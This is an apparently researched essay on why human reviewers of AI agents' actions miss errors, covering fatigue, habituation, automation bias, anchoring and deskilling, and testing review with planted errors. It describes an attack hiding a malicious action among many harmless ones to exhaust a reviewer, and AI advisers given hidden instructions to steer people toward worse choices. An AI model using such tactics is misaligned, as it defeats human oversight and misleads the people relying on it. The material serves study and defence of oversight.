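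A reviewer can miss an error because they can't tell it from a sound proposal, or because they suspect it but don't consider the suspicion strong enough to act on. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these causes. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, measured as Hedges' g), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals published the most striking results, so the true shift could be smaller.

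Some of this reluctance makes sense. Using the symbols from the retailer's calculation, suppose a share p of proposals is wrong, a wrong payment costs L, and a wrongful rejection costs D. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the cheapest policy is to reject a refund when the evidence is more than

((1 − p) / p) × (D / L)

times as likely to come from a wrong refund as from a sound one. If half the refunds are wrong, with L at $200 and D at $30, the threshold is 0.15, so even a refund that looks fairly sound deserves rejection. If 2% are wrong, the threshold is 7.35. A sensible reviewer therefore needs more evidence when errors are rare, and will miss more of them as a result. But the threshold should also reflect what an error costs. If each wrong payment costs $2,000, it falls to about 0.74. A reviewer who gets used to how rare errors are, without thinking about what they cost, will let through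 payments that they should have stopped.

This is a problem for any checkpoint on an improving AI system. If the share of wrong refunds falls from 5% to 2%, the retailer's reviewer must catch about 37% of them to break even, up from about 15%. Meanwhile, the low-prevalence effect will tend to reduce the share the reviewer actually catches.

Feedback may not solve the problem. It helped Mackworth's participants stay alert, but Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in experiments where participants learned after every trial whether they were right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably strengthens the expectation that there will be nothing next time.

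### Familiar warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person encounters repeatedly. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment on habituation in which participants installed apps on their mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. Participants heeded the warnings substantially less over time, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

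The result suggests that people had partly stopped noticing the warnings. If they had simply learned that the warnings weren't worth heeding, a new design should have made little difference. A rested reviewer therefore isn't necessarily attentive, because a break may restore concentration but doesn't change how the approval screen looks.

### When reviewing more catches less

If each review uses up some of the reviewer's attention, sending more harmless actions for review can make the reviewer miss dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts this into a simple model. A reviewer who has already done l reviews catches a dangerous action with probability

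r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to that point. The probability then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 50% after 50 reviews and a floor of 20% after 65.

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a day, with four dangerous ones scattered among them at random. If a person reviews all 200, their chance of catching a dangerous action is 100% for the first 25, averages 61% over the next 40, and stays at 20% for the other 135. The overall average is about 38%, so they catch about 1.5 of the four. If a rule instead selects 50 actions for review, including three of the dangerous ones, the reviewer's average chance of catching each one is 88%. They catch about 2.6, even though the fourth goes ahead unreviewed.

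The gain depends on how well the rule picks out dangerous actions. Fifty actions chosen at random would contain one dangerous action on average, and the reviewer would catch fewer than 0.9 per day. To beat reviewing everything, the 50 must contain more than about 1.7 of the four on average. Order also matters. If the reviewer examined the rule's 50 first and then the other 150, they would catch about 2.9, though the extra 150 reviews would add only about 0.2 of that. This order is usually impossible when an agent must wait for approval before taking its next step, because it can't submit all 200 actions in advance.

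Turan simulated this with 125 coding actions, deliberately weighted towards difficult cases, and an AI model that scored their risk. With C at 25, the best policy was to send 64% of the actions to a person, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review, and never against one that sent 26%. The second policy also began to fail once the attacker added more than about 100 harmless actions.

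Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and says so. The curve doesn't fit Anthropic's testers well. The model's reviewer starts out perfect, while the testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, less than the model's worst case. The vigilance experiments also suggest that attention starts to fade almost immediately, without a long period of perfect performance, and that breaks, which the model doesn't include, can restore it.

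Selecting which actions to review helps even if Turan's exact curve doesn't hold. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that, a rough version of Anthropic's result. Reviewing all 200 actions would catch about 0.3 of the four dangerous ones, and reviewing only the selected 50 would catch about 0.5, so nearly all of them would get through either way.

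### Less review of code, without more reversals

Software development offers some evidence that review becomes less thorough over time. Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenths, comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The approval rate was still far below the 97% for permission prompts, partly because a reviewer can comment on a pull request without approving or rejecting it.

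Reviewers might have approved more of the agents' work because they learned that the agents deserved more trust, because they had too much work, or because they became habituated. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. But better code would also attract more approvals and fewer comments. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, but we would also expect this if the agents had improved. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality directly, so they couldn't settle the question.

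Trust in AI is probably only part of why reviewers approve almost everything. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. Comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those with no detectable use of AI, although some of these may have contained undetected AI-written code.

The best evidence that lighter review can be harmless comes from a company that set out to double its programmers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

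The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer wrote about as many commented reviews per month as before, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Those silent approvals don't seem to have let through many more bad changes, since the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

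This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the remaining reviewers were catching errors. Automated review expanded from about 19% of pull requests to 84% over the same period, and may have caught what people missed. The human reviewers may also have caught few serious errors to begin with, in which case the company lost little when they reviewed less.

Reversals are a crude measure too. A company reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues caution that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that will be hard to maintain. When errors are rare, even a large fall in the catch rate adds little to the share of all proposals that are wrong and get through. If 2% of proposals are wrong and the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, that share rises from 0.8% to 1.4%. A software company can tolerate the increase if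 it can easily undo the extra mistakes, but the increase would matter much more if one of them deleted a customer database.

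## Why attentive reviewers still follow the AI

Even if the retailer removes everything that tires its reviewer, the reviewer may still approve a wrong refund because the agent proposed it. The reviewer could see 50 refunds a day, take regular breaks and read every case carefully, but the agent's proposal would still appear at the top of the screen.

### Automation bias, anchoring and framing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. At the retailer, the agent might propose a refund for non-delivery when the courier's record shows that the customer signed for the parcel. An employee with automation bias might read the record and pay the refund anyway, assuming there is a good reason for it. Or they might not open the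 record because they assume the agent has already checked it.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If a table arrives scratched, an employee working alone might offer the customer $30. An employee who first sees the agent's proposal of $80 might cut it to $60 and feel strict. A number set by a person can have the same effect, and experience may not prevent it. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the prices on property listings. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience anchored to those prices as strongly as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it.

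Framing is how the description of a choice affects the decision. The refund agent could truthfully describe the same person as "a customer with 60 orders" or "a customer making a third claim this year", and the employee might well treat that person differently depending on the description.

Following the AI can also be sensible. Suppose the agent is right about 98% of refunds, an employee judging alone is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 11.6% of refunds, and the agent will be right in 84% of those disagreements. An employee who knows this has good reason to think the agent is probably right, but if they defer every time, they will catch none of its errors. They should still reject the refunds that look wrong to them, because paying one would lose $31 on average (a 15.5% chance of losing $200), while rejecting it would lose about $25.

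You can't tell from an approval which of these influences produced it. Researchers can learn more by making the AI wrong on purpose and checking whether people still follow it.

### What a reviewer needs to see an error

A reviewer can correct only the errors they notice. To notice one, they need either information that didn't come from the AI or enough skill to spot a problem in what the AI shows them. Many workflows supply neither. If this is true, many reviewers can't catch the AI's errors, however attentive they are.

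A reviewer could also stop some errors by rejecting proposals at random, but when 2% of refunds are wrong, each random rejection would save the retailer $4 and cost it $29.40 on average.

The child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County had their own sources and spotted many of the scores that were too low, which supports the claim about information. An experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues shows what can happen when people depend more heavily on the AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people rated the options in ordinary decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote one of the worse options, which was sometimes a product that didn't exist. These advisers multiplied the odds of preferring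 the worse option by roughly five to eight, yet more than 75% of the people who used them called them helpful. Professionals might do better in their own field.

Everything in LangChain's standard approval message comes from the agent. Whether reviewers have the skill to make up for the lack of independent information depends partly on what other work they do during the day.

### When the evidence is in front of the reviewer

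People sometimes accept a wrong answer even when they have the evidence and skill to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard diagnostic categories, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

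Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. These gaps probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions compared with reading without AI, since correct suggestions may have raised the higher figures.

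A trial with heart sounds distinguished what physicians could do from what they did after seeing an AI's answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, recruited 48 people whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant used an AI's help to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its recommendations themselves. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

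Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds.

In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time, so they made nearly twice as many errors as the AI would have made alone. In the last block, each question had two possible answers and the AI always recommended the wrong one. Participants chose the right answer 58% of the time and followed the AI the other 42%. A 58% catch rate would more than pay for the retailer's reviewer, but guessing would have achieved 50%. Because the last block contained no sound recommendations, the result doesn't measure how many of those participants would have rejected.

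Fatigue doesn't explain the decline. In the group that answered first, members' initial classifications of the recordings stayed about equally accurate throughout, but their accuracy fell once they had seen the AI's recommendation.

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation didn't protect participants. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in the block, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm. But it is a reason to doubt that it reliably helps, and it suggests that anchoring wasn't the main problem, because these participants had committed to an answer before the AI offered one.

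Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the claim of 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. In the group that answered first, participants lost confidence in their unaided answers before they lost trust in the AI, even though those answers hadn't become less accurate.

The participants might have noticed the malfunction because it would make them disagree with the AI much more often, but they might also have blamed themselves for the disagreements. Suppose a physician working alone is right about 80% of recordings. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would disagree on about 26% of recordings with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and on 80% with an AI that is always wrong. But a disagreement shows only that one of the two is mistaken. A physician who believes that the AI is 96% accurate, and who never learns the right answers, could easily conclude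 that their own performance has slipped. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

A hospital can interpret the same signal better than an individual physician can. If many physicians start disagreeing with the AI in the same week, they probably haven't all got worse at once. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor for malfunctions across many cases instead of relying on individual physicians under time pressure.

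The trial was artificial in some ways. Participants couldn't examine the patient, and the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 recordings. Every participant also saw the blocks in the same order, which may have affected the results. Even so, the participants had the recordings, and one group had demonstrated its skill on them minutes earlier. Reviewers who have the information and skill to correct an error may still fail to correct it.

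Experts can also give an AI too little weight. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists assessed 200 heart scans with and without AI. Half the scans showed a severely narrowed aortic valve, and the AI identified every one of those. With its help, the cardiologists agreed with each other more often and reported faster, but their diagnosis rates didn't improve. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could make this problem worse.

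### Choices with more than one defensible answer

Much expert work involves decisions on which competent people could reasonably differ, and an AI can influence these decisions without making a mistake. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tests what it describes as the usual assumption, that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

For *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each worked with Claude Code to analyse data on a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme. They had to make four choices about the analysis and then recommend whether to expand the programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options.

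| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Compare levels, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Only farms in the programme |
| Weighting | Count each farm equally | Give more weight to farms that produce more |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

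Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

Across the four analytical choices, the participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

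Anchoring probably contributed. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, often when the participant may not yet have had a view. But participants who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Framing may also have contributed, since the agent made the case for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. Participants could have asked about alternatives, but in 39% of decisions they neither did so nor took a position.

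The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. Its assigned preference there shifted participants by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It suggests that someone can think independently about the last step and still reach a conclusion that the earlier steps had largely settled.

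When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. That doesn't make them dishonest, since people naturally repeat arguments they find convincing, and the participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. The study doesn't establish whether the agent persuaded them or they just went along with it. Either way, a reviewer's written reasons are poor evidence of how much the AI influenced the decision.

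The participants may also have had good reason to trust the agent's technical work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, it was sensible to defer to the agent on technique. But statistical skill isn't enough to decide whether a cooperative should care more about yield per hectare or yield for the money it spends.

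The study used a single task with invented data. KIberblick notes that the participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and that nearly a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. It also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, adds that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to sway on matters they care about.

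The most obvious limitation is that the researchers told the agent to take sides. But ordinary agents seem to favor certain options too. Without that instruction, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten teams use this agent and reach the same conclusion, their agreement may mostly reflect the agent's tendencies.

This study is relevant to the claim that reviewers can correct only what they can see. A reviewer could find every calculation in one of these analyses correct and approve it without noticing that other reasonable choices might have reversed the recommendation.

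### Losing the practice

Skill is one of the two things that let a reviewer see an error, and people keep it by using it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice operators need to take over from it, which she called an irony of automation. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to step in when the system fails. The more reliable the system is, the less often that person does the work, so their skill fades. They also know less about the current state of the process because they have only been watching it. When they do have to take over, the situation is unusual and demands more skill than the routine work did.

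Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and add that people who learn a job with AI may never develop the skill. An employee who decided refunds for ten years before the agent arrived can lose the ability to judge claims, but a new employee who has only ever approved the agent's proposals may not know what a suspicious claim looks like.

The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight such growths. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

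We would expect this result from Bainbridge's argument, but the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients may also have differed. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might instead have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention, and so searched less actively when they worked without it. That would still be a problem if a hospital's AI failed, but doctors might recover from it faster than from a loss of skill.

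*Schwächt KI die Coding-Skills?* (Dobler, 2026) reports an Anthropic study of learning in which developers who had AI help understood their code 17% less well. This supports the worry about new employees more than the one about experienced employees, because understanding code written with AI help is different from keeping a skill acquired years earlier. A direct test of Bainbridge's argument would randomly assign experienced people to work with or without AI for months, then compare how well they do the job unaided.

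Skilled people can choose to keep doing part of the work themselves. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals with varying data science experience using the same agent on a hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output. They finished less of the test as a result, so a company that judges its staff by how much they complete would reward the people who check least.

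## Improving review and testing whether it works

If reviewers get tired, defer to the AI and lose their skills, an organisation could replace its checkpoints or try to repair them. Mitchell and colleagues make the fullest case for repair. They argue that, as AI agents are currently built and used, reviewing their work wears down the attention, judgement and skill that reviewing requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They want companies to treat reviewers' needs as equal in importance to the agent's abilities. Developers would change what reviewers see and when, while the organisations that use agents would change schedules, training and incentives.

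Mitchell and colleagues also worry that the problem could reinforce itself. A tired reviewer tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes when they train the next model, it will produce more such summaries, and reviewers will scrutinise them even less. This is plausible, but they describe it as a risk and don't show that it has happened. Their position paper also tests none of its remedies, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

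### Three objections to repair

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. Following a long plan as it unfolds is harder than judging a document, and agents may improve faster than people can adjust. The distinction seems right, but some of the supporting evidence is weak, including people's own accounts of struggling to concentrate and a study of brain activity during essay writing, which isn't the same as reviewing. A simpler reply is that people are already adapting by reviewing less, like the Claude Code users who turned off some of their permission prompts.

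Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong, can anchor the reviewer's judgment, and can't relieve the fatigue of a long shift. Their argument is weaker against automated checks, which don't depend on anyone's attention. Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, yet Mitchell and colleagues give such checks only a supporting role.

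The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that regulations require oversight now, and that any agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. Even if all of this is true, it may not justify the retailer's checkpoint, which costs more than it saves once the agent makes few enough mistakes. The law could still require the checkpoint, but that wouldn't make it useful. The reply is much stronger where errors are common or very expensive.

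### Changing what the reviewer does

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, to prevent anchoring, but the evidence for this is disappointing. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own on difficult cases. Those who answered first scored 82% once they had seen the AI's opinion, and those who saw it first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9%. Answering first didn't protect people in the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues either.

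The clinicians' trial doesn't directly test a checkpoint, though. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so seeing its answer early usually helped. A checkpoint is meant to catch the cases the AI gets wrong, and an average over all cases shows little about those.

In the trial, clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but Everett and colleagues saw signs that it didn't. An organisation that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the reviewer's answer from the AI as well.

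Even if recording a view before seeing the AI's doesn't improve the reviewer's decision, it shows what the reviewer would have done alone, and therefore how often the AI changed their mind for the worse. If reviewers did this for all 1,000 refunds, they would have to decide each one from scratch, which would waste much of the agent's work. The retailer could have them do it for a random 50 instead.

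Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to ask the reviewer a question that requires some thought. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so choosing the version reviewers preferred would have meant choosing a less effective one.

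A manager reviewing the retailer's plan to refund everyone whose parcel went missing in the storm might notice that it assumes everyone who claims a missing parcel really lost one. But more prompts aren't necessarily better. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several remedies together, while Ghosh and colleagues found that combining their two kinds of question might be ineffective or even harmful. Remedies as different as breaks and prompts may well combine better, but someone would have to test that.

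Mitchell and colleagues also suggest grouping related actions. The agent finishes a coherent piece of work and shows all the proposed changes together, so the reviewer makes one decision with more context. If the retailer groups refunds by address, the five claims that looked unremarkable an hour apart will appear side by side. However, one careless click then approves the whole group. Grouping is also impossible if the agent needs the result of one action before it can propose the next.

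### Checks and evidence that don't come from the agent

Software can check anything that doesn't require judgement, such as whether a refund exceeds the price paid. AI models can check more. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five models as supervisors that could intervene at checkpoints in other agents' work. The best two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, improved results by 29.1 and 27.5 points after a penalty for interruptions. They also did the most reasoning at each checkpoint. Most of the supervisors rarely raised false alarms, but GPT-6 Luna raised them in 8 of 25 successful runs. False alarms did little harm in this test because the agent could still finish its task. They would do more harm at the retailer if each one delayed a customer's refund.

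A good automated check lets the reviewer concentrate on the proposals most likely to be wrong. Suppose it flags 40 of the retailer's 1,000 proposals, including 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Only about 0.4% of the other 960 are wrong, too few to justify having a person review them all. Among the flagged proposals, 40% are wrong, and seeing errors this often should also make the reviewer less reluctant to reject.

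The reviewer still needs evidence the agent hasn't selected or summarised. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. The retailer can make errors easier to detect by taking the delivery record directly from the courier's system and the price from the order database, and showing both beside the agent's proposal. The reviewer can then see that the customer signed for the parcel, even if the agent's summary omits the signature.

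Reviewers need to know what to look for as well as have access to the evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem, or saw evidence of it and misinterpreted it. A refund screen could help by naming the check that would settle the case, such as "compare the signature date with the date of the complaint".

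### Rotation and separation of roles

Breaks and rotation address the fall in catch rate over a session. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport baggage screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that screeners at one European airport usually change position about every 20 minutes. The retailer's reviewers could also spend part of each day deciding refunds without the agent. This is one of Mitchell and colleagues' suggestions for preserving skill, and it would let new employees develop it.

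They also want to separate reviewers from anyone who gains from approval. If a manager's bonus depends on clearing the refund queue by evening, somebody else should approve the payments. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't remove the reviewer's interest in finishing sooner, which can matter if rejecting a proposal takes more work than approving it.

### When rejecting takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of that extra work on 2,784 people. Participants were told they were checking emissions figures that an AI had extracted from tables in company reports, but the researchers had chosen the figures and inserted the errors. Everyone could mark a figure as correct or incorrect, but a randomly selected group also had to type the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect.

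That group accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, and its overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. Beck and colleagues found no difference in accuracy after adjusting for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject figures, without making them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones.

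Whether this matters depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Wrongful rejections cost the retailer $294 a day, while each percentage point of catch rate is worth $40 a day. Requiring corrected values could eliminate every wrongful rejection and still lose the retailer money if the catch rate fell by more than about seven points.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and a second group correct the ones the first flags. The retailer's reviewer could then reject a suspicious $84 refund with one click and leave a colleague to work out the right amount. Rejecting an answer would no longer mean having to correct it, although Beck and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

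The experiment also casts doubt on some other ways to improve review. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because the bonus was small or because people were already trying. Among the 1,230 participants surveyed about AI a week earlier, those more sceptical of it caught more errors and were more accurate. They also rejected more correct figures, which would be a drawback of hiring only sceptics.

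These were online workers doing ten short checks, and four of the seven figures that counted towards their scores were wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The retailer would need to measure the effect on its own reviewers.

### Planted errors

To measure a catch rate, the retailer needs cases where it already knows the answer. It can plant known errors in the review queue and have the payment system block them even if the reviewer approves them. Schwaninger and Wales trace the basic principles of this idea, which is older than airport security, to work on radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

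Airports now routinely use threat image projection, and many countries require it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The projections measure performance and also make threat images more common, which may reduce the low-prevalence effect.

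Buser and colleagues compared 728 screeners' results on about 1.2 million planted images over four years with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. A screener whose detection rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, so planted images help identify who is better at finding real threats. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images probably won't catch 90% of real threats.

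The retailer could plant 20 errors a day for about $24 in reviewing time. A good way to make one is to take a refund whose correct outcome is known and change one detail. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, uses this approach so that the tester knows exactly what the reviewer should find.

The test result depends on which errors the retailer plants. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of misspelled or invented values, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. If the retailer plants mostly typing mistakes, it will learn little about how well reviewers catch forged photographs. It should report results separately for each kind of error, and weight each result by how often real errors of that kind occur and how much they cost.

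Planted errors also bypass the agent, so they don't test the whole workflow. To test all of it, the retailer needs its own covert tests, such as having a colleague submit a false claim through the ordinary customer form. Buser and colleagues also recommend keeping covert tests because screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that nothing was projected.

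### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches six of ten planted errors. The observed catch rate is 60%, but the reviewer might have been lucky or unlucky. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where s is the share caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With s = 0.6 and n = 10, this is (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or roughly 31% to 83%. That range includes the retailer's break-even rate of about 37%, so ten planted errors can't settle whether the checkpoint pays. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 50% to 69%, comfortably above the break-even rate. Both intervals cover only the luck of the draw. They don't allow for planted errors being easier than real ones.

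The retailer can reach 100 planted errors faster by combining results from several reviewers. Testing ten people with ten planted errors each gives a fair estimate of how well the checkpoint works, but doesn't show which of them are good at the job. The estimate is somewhat less precise than the formula implies if the reviewers differ in skill.

For comparing people, Buser and colleagues use reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. They needed about 100 projections per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication. Reliability rises with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

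R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the current reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. Doubling the number of projections from 100 to 200 raises reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82.

Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the scores have consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 projections in the first half-year and 324 in the last. More were needed later because most screeners were finding over 90% of the projections, so their scores differed little. The screeners may have become more skilled or may have learned to recognise the images, but the data don't show which.

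### Signals from ordinary work

Planted errors are only a small part of what reviewers see, so monitoring their real decisions is useful too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend longer on complicated cases. If someone takes four seconds over a refund with three photographs and a disputed signature, they can't have examined it properly. But a long review isn't necessarily a careful one. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether or not they judged it correctly, although those who spent longer on the whole task tended to be more accurate.

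Edit and rejection rates are ambiguous by themselves. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that a bank's claim to have human approval should fail if the logs show reflexive acceptance. This is a good standard, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show that acceptance is reflexive. Planted errors help distinguish a better agent from a less attentive reviewer. If rejections of real proposals fall while the catch rate on planted errors stays the same, the agent has probably improved. If both fall, the reviewer is probably paying less attention.

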